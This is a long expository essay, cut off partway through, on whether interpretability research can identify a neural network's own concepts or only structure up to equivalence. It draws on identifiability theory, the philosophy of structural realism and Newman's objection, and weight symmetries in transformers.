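# Can interpretability recover a model's actual concepts, or only structure up to equivalence?

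## What would it mean to recover a model's concepts?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work inside. Engineers design the training procedure, but that procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and nobody can work out the behaviour just by looking at the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that traces how a network's internal computations cause its outputs. Many of its findings amount to claims that some part of a network is the model's concept of something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, refusing a harmful request, or honesty.

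Claims to have found a model's concept often have rivals. For example, one part of the network may pass every test for being the concept of honesty, but so may a different part, or the same part divided up differently. Perhaps one candidate is right and the tests were too weak to pick it out. Or perhaps the tests have established only what the candidates have in common, and there is nothing more to find. Deciding between these possibilities takes some mathematics and philosophy, but first we need to be clear about what "concept" means.

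### Networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for a particular input is an activation. If the list has 4,000 entries, the activation is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. The dot product of an activation with a direction of unit length measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

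The entries of the list also give the space a set of axes, called a basis, and it matters whether those axes are meaningful. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts two places in a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots. In the hidden part of the transformer's feed-forward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. The network's own operations therefore single out these axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such operation, so rotating its axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves the relevant computation unchanged.

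A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, usually by a direction or a subspace. Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions almost at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

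A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behavior. In a standard example, Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracted the average over matched prompts that it answers. The difference is a direction, and shifting activations forward or backward along it can make the model refuse or comply. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it, because undiscovered structures may also have a causal effect on refusal.

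A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation *h* as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. This can be written *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary vectors and the entries of *z* are their weights. In the standard version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries of *z*, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. A researcher must choose a property before training a probe, but with an SAE, a person or another language model assigns the labels after training by looking at the inputs that activate each dictionary vector most strongly.

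A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as carrying out a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision algorithm that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component performs a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles. Such an explanation has a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that implements it.

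### Vehicle, role and content

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a name in any human language. This broad definition leaves open what sort of thing a researcher should look for. The sentence "this direction is the model's concept of honesty" combines three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

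Recovering a concept can mean finding its vehicle, the internal variable that the computation uses. This requires identifying the right variable, such as a particular direction rather than a neighbouring one or a plane that contains it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the property of the input that it stands for. Even for the vehicle, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses of the word in the literature: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit.

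The sentence also implies that the direction plays a certain role, in that certain things cause it to vary and its variation has certain effects. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a causal role as necessary for representation. Its example is a person navigating with a map. One could infer from the map that a certain ink was available at the factory, but nothing in the person's behaviour is related to ink, so the map does not represent that fact for them. Different vehicles can play the same role. For example, two networks might each have a variable that tracks harmful requests and triggers refusal, but the directions that carry it might have nothing in common.

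A variable also has content, which is what it is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why content is hard to determine, using a case from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A certain brain state usually occurs when a dog is present, but in poor light a horse sets it off too. The state could be about dogs, and mistaken in the second case, or about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and correct both times. The record of what sets it off fits either reading. An account of content therefore has to allow for error, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same point about a network. Steering Anthropic's model Claude with a Golden Gate Bridge feature led it to describe its own physical form as the bridge. Calling that a misapplication of the concept requires a standard of correct use that is independent of the model's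 output.

Some philosophers would merge two of the three. According to conceptual role semantics, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, a concept is its role in inference. For example, part of what makes a concept the concept *dog* is that it supports the conclusion *animal*. If so, recovering the full role also recovers the content. Landau and Keren review other theories, which tie content to the function that a state acquired through evolution, learning or design. On those theories, even a perfect map of present causes and effects could fail to determine the content.

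### What evidence can and cannot fix

Suppose a sealed machine takes in a number *x* and returns *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers inside it. If an input of 2 returns 10, then *a* + *b* = 5, and further trials only confirm this. The machine might have *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, or *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, or *a* = −100 and *b* = 105. Adding any amount to *a* and subtracting it from *b* leaves every output unchanged.

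All the pairs that sum to 5 form an equivalence class, a set of descriptions that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Here the sum is identifiable, but *a* and *b* are not. More generally, Joshi and colleagues describe an identifiable quantity as one that is constant within each equivalence class and varies from one class to another. We can therefore learn from the data whether the sum is positive, but not whether *a* is larger than *b*, however many more trials of the same kind we run.

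Extra assumptions can shrink the class. If the analyst assumes that exactly one of the two numbers is zero, only (5, 0) and (0, 5) remain, and the pair is identifiable up to a swap. Many theorems about representations have this form, with "permutation and rescaling" in place of "a swap", and the sparsity penalty in an SAE is a similar assumption. The guarantee fails if the assumption is false. A machine that contains 2 and 3 produces exactly the same data, so the analyst who assumed a zero would get the wrong answer. A new kind of evidence is safer when it is available. For example, disconnecting *b* changes the output to *ax*, which gives *a* directly.

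"Recovering" a feature can thus mean several things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates six levels of claim. The weakest is that activations carry some statistical trace of the feature. The second is that a decoder of a stated type can read the feature's value accurately, and the third is that the analyst has recovered the directions themselves, up to order, sign and scale. The other three are that the reconstruction can replace the original activation without changing the model's behaviour, that intervening on the feature works through the claimed pathway, and that the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. The review does not present these as a hierarchy in which each level implies the ones before it. It notes that a feature's values can be readable even when the dictionary that generated the activations is unidentifiable, so a probe can work perfectly and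 still leave the question of the vehicle open.

### Three inference problems

Arguments about identifiability in neural networks draw on results about quite different problems.

In the sealed machine example, the analyst sees a network's inputs and outputs and tries to infer its weights. As Barez and colleagues note, two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so even perfect knowledge of a network's behaviour may not determine what happens inside it.

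Inferring **representations from an output distribution** is a different task. The analyst knows how some observed outputs are distributed, assumes that unseen variables produced them, and tries to recover those variables. Joshi and colleagues use an autoencoder to show why this is difficult. An autoencoder is a pair of functions in which an encoder *r* turns data *x* into a few internal coordinates and a decoder *q* turns the coordinates back into data. For any invertible map *m*, applying *m*⁻¹ after the encoder and *m* before the decoder gives a new pair that reconstructs the data exactly as well, since *q*(*m*(*m*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*)). But if one coordinate used to follow speech and another music, each may now follow a blend of both. A similar question for language models is what one can infer about a model's internal vectors from its next-word probabilities alone.

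Interpretability usually tries to describe a network whose weights are fully known. A researcher can read every weight, record every activation on any input, overwrite any of them and run the model again. Even with unlimited time, the researcher would still be unsure which shorter description of all this to accept. Size and cost limit what people can check in a large model, but Méloux and colleagues removed those limits by training networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. One of these networks, which computed the logical function XOR, still had many explanations that passed their tests.

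Several descriptions can be true without causing a problem. If we open the sealed machine and find that *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, we can correctly say either "it doubles the input, triples the input and adds the results" or "it multiplies the input by five". These descriptions differ only in detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore count explanations as incompatible only when they address the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the model. Such cases make it hard to speak of *the* model's concept.

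It is easy to shift from describing a known object to recovering hidden variables, and this happens most often with SAEs. The activations are fully known, but researchers model them as data from a hidden sparse process, *h* = *D\*z\** + noise, and ask whether training recovers the true dictionary *D\**. This lets them apply theorems about hidden variables, but it assumes that *D\** exists. The sealed machine contained definite values of *a* and *b*, whether or not anyone could discover them, whereas a language model has definite weights, but whether they contain a true dictionary is part of what is in dispute. Barez and colleagues state this condition themselves, writing of recovering the true features "if such features exist".

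The content of a state, meaning what it is about, is a partial exception to this. If content depends on how the state acquired its function, then knowing all the weights is not enough to determine it. Determining it also requires facts from outside the network, about its training or use.

### The two answers

One view is that interpretability can recover a model's actual concepts. On this view, a trained network has variables that its computation really uses, and the correct description names them. Rival descriptions remain only because the tests so far have been too weak, just as rival values of *a* remain only because nobody has yet disconnected *b*. Finer interventions and well-founded assumptions should shrink the equivalence class until only trivial differences of order and scale remain. Williams and colleagues, who reject this view, quote a description of its aim as "carving neural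 networks at their joints". Its defenders can reply that a network is a causal system in which only some variables make a difference, and that in some layers the network's own operations single out particular axes.

The other answer is that interpretability can recover only structure up to equivalence, the pattern of relations that all the surviving descriptions share. Joshi and colleagues compare choosing internal variables to choosing between Cartesian and polar coordinates. Both describe the same geometric relations, and it would be odd to ask which of them is the plane's own. Some descriptions are still false, such as one that gives the sum as 6 when it is 5. This position is related to structural realism, the view that science gives knowledge of relations among things but not of what the things are in themselves. On a cautious version, the model may have concepts of its own that no evidence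 can reach, while on a bolder version nothing exists beyond the shared structure.

Both answers are claims about what is true of the network, but a researcher may want less than that. Joshi and colleagues distinguish ontological faithfulness, which means describing what is really there, from instrumental adequacy, which requires only that an explanation serve its purpose. A "deception feature" might allow reliable prediction and steering and still be a useful fiction. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. That standard may be enough for many purposes. But a feature can meet it whichever answer is true, so successful steering does not by itself favour either one.

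## Does knowing only the structure of something say anything about it?

The view that interpretability can recover only structure has a precedent in structural realism, which limits our knowledge of unobservable things to the relations among them. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge is almost empty, because if we know only the structure of some hidden things, we know only how many of them there are. His argument does not depend on what the hidden things are, so anyone who thinks interpretability recovers only structure needs an answer to it.

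### What survived the ether

Structural realism grew out of a dispute about whether to believe what successful theories imply about unobservable things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we should, because it would be a miracle if a badly mistaken theory predicted so well. The opposing argument, known as the pessimistic meta-induction, is that because scientists have abandoned many theories that predicted well, we should expect them to abandon our current ones too.

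Both arguments seem to apply to Augustin Fresnel's nineteenth-century theory of light, which treated light as vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid thought to fill all space. The theory correctly predicted, for example, that the shadow of a small disk has a bright spot at its centre (Smithson, 2017, *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*). Physicists later replaced it with James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which light is a wave in the electromagnetic field and there is no elastic solid. Yet Fresnel's equations for light passing from one medium to another appear unchanged in Maxwell's theory.

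Henri Poincaré thought these equations were what Fresnel had got right. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) quotes the passage from *Science and Hypothesis* where he explains that equations express relations, and that the relations are real even when our names for the related things change. "Something which we called motion, we now call electric current," he wrote, and both names are images we substitute for "the real objects which Nature will hide from our eyes".

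John Worrall revived this idea in 1989 to accept both arguments. On his account, Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure, so his theory's success was no miracle, and the loss of the ether is no reason to doubt that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes him as saying that the continuity "is one of form or structure, not of content".

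The case may be unusually tidy. Worrall accepted that old equations often survive only as approximations, as Newton's do within general relativity. Michael Redhead, though sympathetic to structural realism, doubted that even this always preserves the structure. For example, the order in which one multiplies certain quantities matters in quantum mechanics but not in the classical limit. Stathis Psillos objected that more than structure survived, since Fresnel had also relied on the conservation of energy. Stemeroff (2022) points out that unless the old and new theories represent the same reality in some sense, scientists could be reusing equations merely out of practical habit.

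### Russell's version

Bertrand Russell reached structural realism through a theory of perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) he held that we are directly aware only of our percepts, such as colours and sounds, and must infer everything else from them. Frigg and Votsis identify two principles behind this inference: different percepts have different causes, and the relations between percepts correspond to relations between their causes that have the same logical properties. For example, we hear some notes as higher than others, so the stimuli must also form a series in some respect, but we cannot tell from hearing what that respect is. Russell concluded that we should be agnostic about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties.

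*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) illustrates what "same structure" means with a group of people, some of whom know each other. Suppose we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure because we can pair them one to one so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. In general, a set *A* with a relation *R* has the same structure as a set *B* with a relation *S* if there is a one-to-one pairing *f* of *A* with *B* such that, for all *x* and *y* in *A*, *R*(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism, and it can exist even when *R* and *S* are very different kinds of relation, such as knowing someone and being joined by a line.

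Newman found Russell's position attractive. He compared the knowledge of the external world it allows us to what a blind man could learn about a picture from someone else's description. He thought such a description could include a good deal, for example that matter consists of atoms. The London Underground "consists of atoms" in the same sense, because we can describe the layout of each station separately and then draw a map on which every station is a single dot. Whether a system divides up in this way depends only on its pattern of connections.

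Russell and Worrall are both epistemic structural realists, who hold that hidden things have natures we cannot know. Epistemic structural realists disagree about how much we cannot know. On a mild version, we know which properties and relations the hidden objects have, but not the objects themselves. On Russell's version, we know only logical facts about the relations, such as whether a relation that holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c* must also hold between *a* and *c*.

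Newman was arguing against the epistemic form of structural realism, which holds that we can know only the structure of the world. In 1998, James Ladyman and Steven French proposed an ontic form, which holds that structure is all there is, so there is nothing else for us to be ignorant of. The cautious and bold versions of the structural view of neural networks differ in the same way.

### Newman's objection

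The argument starts from Russell's position, in which we know that the external world consists of objects and that some relation *R* among them gives them a certain structure *W*. We know nothing else about *R*.

The next step concerns what counts as a relation. In the logic that Russell used, a relation between two things amounts to a set of ordered pairs, and any set of pairs will do. Suppose that our theory of some hidden things is that a relation orders four of them in a line. Take any four objects and call them *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The set

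{(*a*, *b*), (*a*, *c*), (*a*, *d*), (*b*, *c*), (*b*, *d*), (*c*, *d*)}

is a relation, and it puts them in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Writing it down required no knowledge of the objects, which could be two electrons, a song and a prime number. Other sets of pairs produce the other 23 orders. The theory is therefore true of any world with at least four hidden things, and all it tells us is that there are at least four.

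Four objects can be given any structure, not only a line. They form 16 ordered pairs, counting the pair of each object with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of pairs, which include every possible pattern of connections among the four. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) gives a general proof. Let *W* be the structure that a relation *R* produces on a set *U*, and let *V* be any other set of the same size. Let *f* be a function that pairs off the members of *U* and *V*, and let *R*′ be the relation on *V* that holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*. Then *V* with *R*′ has structure *W*. If the structure involves several relations, the same step works for each.

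The claim that "the hidden world has structure *W* under some relation" is therefore true whenever the hidden world contains the right number of things. An experiment could test this claim only by counting those things.

Newman took the particular relation Russell had in mind to be causal continuity, roughly the link between an event and its immediate causes and effects. He argued that naming this relation does not save Russell's doctrine. If we know what causal continuity is, we know something about the external world besides its structure, and the doctrine is false. If we do not, "causal continuity" is only a name for whatever relation produces *W*, and the doctrine is trivial.

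Russell's April 1928 letter to Newman is usually read as conceding the point and adding that he had been assuming more than structure all along, for instance that percepts are continuous in space and time with their causes. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, which would change how we understand Russell's response but would not affect the theorem.

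### The Ramsey sentence

Many later structural realists express structure with a device that the philosopher Frank Ramsey invented. They write a theory as a single sentence and separate its terms for observable things from its terms for hidden ones. They then replace each hidden term with a variable and put "there are some properties and relations such that" at the front. If the theory is Θ(*O*, *H*), with observational terms *O* and hidden terms *H*, its Ramsey sentence is ∃*X* Θ(*O*, *X*).

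Grover Maxwell, who brought Ramsey sentences into structural realism, gave the example "if a radium atom decays radioactively, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks". Its Ramsey sentence is "there are two properties such that, if anything has both, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks". This still implies that the two hidden properties exist, but no longer identifies them as being radium and decaying. The words "Geiger counter" and "clicks" keep their ordinary meanings.

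Those ordinary meanings limit what Newman's construction can do. Here is an example adapted from Smithson, with a clicking counter as the observable part. Suppose a theory's Ramsey sentence is that there are three distinct hidden things *x*, *y* and *z*, that one relation holds from *x* to *z* and from *y* to *z*, that another holds from *z* to *x*, and that some counter clicks. Given any three hidden things, we can supply both relations by listing pairs, but listing pairs can't make a counter click. So the sentence is true exactly when a counter clicks and there are at least three hidden things.

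Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, states the general result that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of hidden objects. A model here is a set of objects and relations that makes the theory true, and it is empirically correct if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world. People often shorten this to "the theory's observable consequences are true and there are enough hidden objects". Frigg and Votsis warn that this version is too weak, because both conditions can hold while the Ramsey sentence is false. The same model must match the observations and have the right number of hidden objects.

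The objection therefore has two versions. The version against Russell's pure structure leaves only a claim about how many things there are. The version against the Ramsey sentence also leaves everything the theory implies about observable things, which is a lot of content, but hardly any of it concerns what is hidden. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, a leading alternative to realism, holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about the observable world. Ketland complains that structural realism, stated with Ramsey sentences, is more or less the same view.

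Philosophers often conflate the two versions, partly because they call both "Newman's objection", although neither Newman nor Russell used Ramsey sentences. The result about Ramsey sentences also relies on Newman's construction. The difference between the versions disappears in an extreme case. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) notes that if we replace every term in a theory, including the observational ones, at most information about number remains. Russell was in a similar position regarding the external world, because he counted all of it as unobserved.

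This confusion has led some defenders of structural realism to answer the wrong objection. In 2007, Worrall took the objection to be that a Ramsey sentence amounts to a claim about number, and Ketland replies that the theorem contradicts this. Elie Zahar argued that a Ramsey sentence has further content because it implies generalisations, such as that all copper is denser than water, which go beyond reports about particular pieces of copper. Frigg and Votsis answer that an opponent of realism can believe those generalisations too. A realist needs the sentence to make a substantial claim about things nobody can observe.

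### Replies and their costs

Newman's construction works because any list of pairs counts as a relation, so the obvious reply is to disallow most lists. Newman considered this reply himself, and called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, as with the list that put *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order. David Lewis later argued that some properties and relations are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities and differences whatever our interests. If only natural relations count, the claim that some relation orders these four things in a line could well be false.

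Psillos objects that we cannot tell from structure alone which relations are natural, so the appeal to natural relations gives up the claim that we know only structure. Naturalness also may not survive changes of theory. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi point out that being green and being hot once seemed natural properties but turned out to be disjunctive, each covering several different conditions. If the properties we now consider natural also turn out to be disjunctive, structural realists again face the problem of theory change that they hoped to avoid.

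*Ramsey equivalence* questions whether naturalness goes beyond structure. A group in algebra is as purely structural as anything could be, yet certain combinations of its objects have a special status. The paper also raises the concern that the restriction to natural properties makes too much depend on wording. The theories "something is *F*" and "something is not *G*", where *G* means not-*F*, differ only in notation. But if the only natural property is one that everything has, the first theory's Ramsey sentence, "there is a natural property that something has", is true, and the second's, "there is a natural property that something lacks", is false. We could also admit any property definable from the natural ones. But if definitions may refer to individual objects, "is *a* or *b*" is definable, as is membership in any finite list, and Newman's problem returns.

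Another way to limit the relations is to keep those we already understand from observation. Some terms apply to both visible and invisible things. For instance, a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride is shaped like an octahedron, and "octahedron" means the same there as it does for a block of wood. If such terms keep their meanings in the Ramsey sentence, an arbitrary list can't satisfy them, so we gain some knowledge of hidden things. But Peter Ainsworth proved that a similar theorem then applies to the remaining terms. We would learn that hidden things have certain shapes and sizes, but nothing about the relations that only hidden things have, which are often the ones a theory introduces to explain the rest.

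Melia and Saatsi also propose building laws into the sentence. They would add "as a matter of physical law" to "there is some hidden property that goes with this observable one", so that a list of objects that merely happens to match would no longer qualify. Smithson asks why someone who distrusts a theory's account of hidden properties should trust its account of the laws that connect them, since beliefs about laws change too. Physicists once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held necessarily for any two bodies with mass, but it fails for extremely massive ones. Ladyman's ontic version similarly treats structure as a matter of what must and could happen, and does not identify relations with sets of pairs, so it has to accept necessity as a basic feature of the world.

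Smithson's own proposal seems to me the least demanding of these restrictions, because it uses only an argument that most structural realists already accept. Structural realists believe in hidden structure because it explains why predictions succeed, so they can limit their claim to the relations that provide the explanation. This excludes an arbitrary list of pairs, which does not explain the bright spot in the disk's shadow.

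As Smithson concedes, it still goes beyond structure, because "explains" has to keep its ordinary meaning. It also offers nothing to anyone who rejects Putnam's argument.

Votsis accepts Newman's theorem but denies that it makes structural knowledge trivial. Suppose someone counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects, then counts them together and gets 256. Arithmetic shows that 133 + 123 = 256 without any counting, but the total is still a useful fact about the piles. Similarly, set theory guarantees that some relation among the hidden things has structure *W*, but scientists arrive at *W* by studying observable relations and could have arrived at a different structure.

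The comparison is weaker than it looks. Arithmetic allows only one total for the two piles, so a count can be wrong, but set theory allows every structure of the right size at once, so the claim that some relation has structure *W* must be true if the number of objects is right. Votsis agrees that this claim alone is uninformative. On his account, the structural realist's claim is informative because it attributes *W* to the particular system whose effects we observe. That link depends on Russell's principle that relations between causes correspond to relations between percepts, so Votsis too has limited which relations count.

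Even with the link in place, many different relations share structure *W*, and we cannot tell which of them is the real one. Votsis thinks realists can accept this, and quotes W. V. O. Quine's remark "Save the structure and you save all," but this won't satisfy someone who wants to know what the hidden relation is.

### Fixing the relations first

Newman held that claims about structure are informative when they concern the structure that a specified relation produces. For example, some relation orders any four stones in a line, but "heavier than" does so only if no two of them weigh the same, and we need a balance to find that out.

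*The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) makes the same point about isomorphism, that whether two things have the same structure depends on which relations must be preserved. The whole numbers and the fractions have the same structure if we only require that they can be paired off one to one. They have different structures if the pairing must also preserve order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. The relations also have to be chosen before looking for a match, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can define a relation as whatever list of pairs makes the match work.

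Unlike Russell, who could not inspect the relations among the causes of percepts, interpretability researchers can measure the angle between two directions in a network, or change one activation and record what happens to another. The claim that four particular directions lie at right angles to one another is purely structural, and it can be false. But the claim that some function matches a network's activations to the steps of a particular algorithm doesn't specify the function, just as Russell didn't specify *R*. Without limits on the function, [almost any algorithm will match](#).

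Researchers who limit which functions they allow have to justify the limit on grounds other than the match itself. If they allow only linear functions, for instance, they have to explain why the network's concepts should be linear.

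## What can change inside a network while its behaviour stays the same?

Some changes to a network's weights alter its activations without altering any output. A description of the network that depends on which version of the weights we have is therefore hard to call the network's own. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a symmetry of this kind as a function φ on the weights such that, for every θ, the networks with weights θ and φ(θ) give the same output for every input.

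### Two hidden units

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit copies one input, so the inputs 1 and 7 produce the activation (1, 7). With output weights (8, 1), the output is 8 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 15.

We can now change the first layer's weights so that the hidden units compute 0.6*h*₁ − 0.8*h*₂ and 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the old activations. This rotates the activation by about 53 degrees, from (1, 7) to (−5, 5). Rotating the output weights in the same way turns (8, 1) into (4, 7), and the output is 4 × (−5) + 7 × 5 = 15. The two networks give the same output for every input, because a dot product does not change when both vectors rotate together. But each hidden unit now depends on a mixture of the inputs instead of a single one.

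The rotation no longer preserves the output if the hidden units apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first network still outputs 15, since 1 and 7 are both positive. In the second network, the ReLU changes (−5, 5) to (0, 5), so the output is 7 × 5 = 35.

Two other changes still leave the output at 15. We can swap the units, which gives the activation (7, 1) and output weights (1, 8). We can also double the first unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, which gives the activation (2, 7) and output weights (4, 1). The scaling factor has to be positive, because a negative one would make the unit's value negative, and the ReLU would set it to zero.

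The network computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*), where σ applies the same function to each hidden unit. Replacing *W*₁ with *MW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹, where *M* is an invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged if σ(*Mz*) = *M*σ(*z*) for every *z*. Without σ, any invertible *M* works. With σ, *M* can always reorder the hidden units. If σ is ReLU, *M* can also scale each unit by a positive number. If σ is tanh, *M* can instead flip the signs of units, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*).

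### Transformers

The residual stream of a transformer behaves much like the example without the ReLU. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that we can rotate it freely. Between blocks, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. Rotation does not change lengths, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. We can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation *Q*, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of *Q*, without changing the outputs. The same *Q* has to apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote.

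Normalisation usually includes two further steps that pick out particular directions. One multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. A matrix multiplication always follows, so we can fold the gains into that matrix. The other step, used in an older method called LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the component along the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This leaves RMSNorm without gains, and we can then apply any rotation to the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the network's behaviour. We can't do the same with uneven stretching, because it would change the lengths of different activations by different factors.

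Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with the axes, then deleted those axes. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on the tasks they tested. The deletion caused the small loss, since the rotation alone doesn't change the model's outputs.

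Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, can be altered even more freely without changing what the network does. A head computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at another, and their dot product determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. If the stream holds *x* at the first position and *y* at the second, written as rows, this score is *xW*_Q*W*_Kᵀ*y*ᵀ. Only the product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ matters, so we can put any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors without changing the score. The same is true of the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head copies. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of an attention layer. The theorem requires all the matrices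 to have full rank and the heads to have different query-key products, which is true of almost all weights.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the query-key freedom. It encodes the distance between two positions as a rotation placed between *W*_Q and *W*_Kᵀ, so an inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with the rotations for every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that the only matrices that do so rotate and rescale each consecutive pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this cuts the freedom from 64² = 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64. Rotary position encoding does not affect the value-output freedom.

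Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million dimensions along which the parameters of a 110-million-parameter transformer with standard attention can change without affecting its output. When they made these kinds of changes to GPT-2 models, the outputs stayed the same to machine precision. The count includes only symmetries that act on one layer at a time, so it leaves out rotations of the residual stream, which change every layer together. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

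### What makes a basis privileged

The failed rotation in the ReLU example shows why the hidden layer of a feed-forward block has a privileged basis. Training could still favour particular axes in the residual stream, even though it can be rotated without changing the network's behaviour.

If we rotated a half-trained network, it would give the same outputs at that moment but could learn differently from then on. The main suspected cause is Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, using a running record of that weight's past gradients. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that this procedure is compatible with sign flips and rescaling but not with rotation.

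Training with Adam produces a few residual-stream entries with extremely large values. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent show this much less. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested Adam's role by making it keep its running averages of gradients in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes carry anything meaningful, which outliers do not show. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, they compared the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones. For each unit in another model, they found the single axis whose activity correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, whereas it would have made no difference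 if the axes were arbitrary. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched human brain recordings and linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than the randomly rotated ones did. But the best rotation the researchers could find did much better still, which is why they call the axes "partially canonical".

De Varda and colleagues also followed smaller models through training. The advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 at the start, too small to distinguish from zero, and reached about 0.014 by the end, so most of it comes from training rather than the architecture. They suggest the Adam optimizer as a possible cause but did not test it.

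I think "privileged" has two meanings here. A feed-forward neuron's axis is privileged because the computation would give different results without it. The residual stream's axes are privileged only in the sense that training left somewhat more recognisable information along them, and anyone could rotate the residual streams of those 12 models without changing their output. Neither meaning implies that each axis represents a single concept. As de Varda and colleagues note, a unit can respond to several unrelated things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would.

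### When behaviour fixes the weights

The symmetries described so far limit what we can learn about a network's weights from its behaviour. For some networks, mathematicians have proved that this is the only limit, so anyone who knew the output for every possible input could work out the weights up to these symmetries.

Héctor Sussmann proved the first result of this kind in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. With a single input, such a network computes

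*f*(*x*) = *d* + Σ *aᵢ* tanh(*bᵢx* + *cᵢ*).

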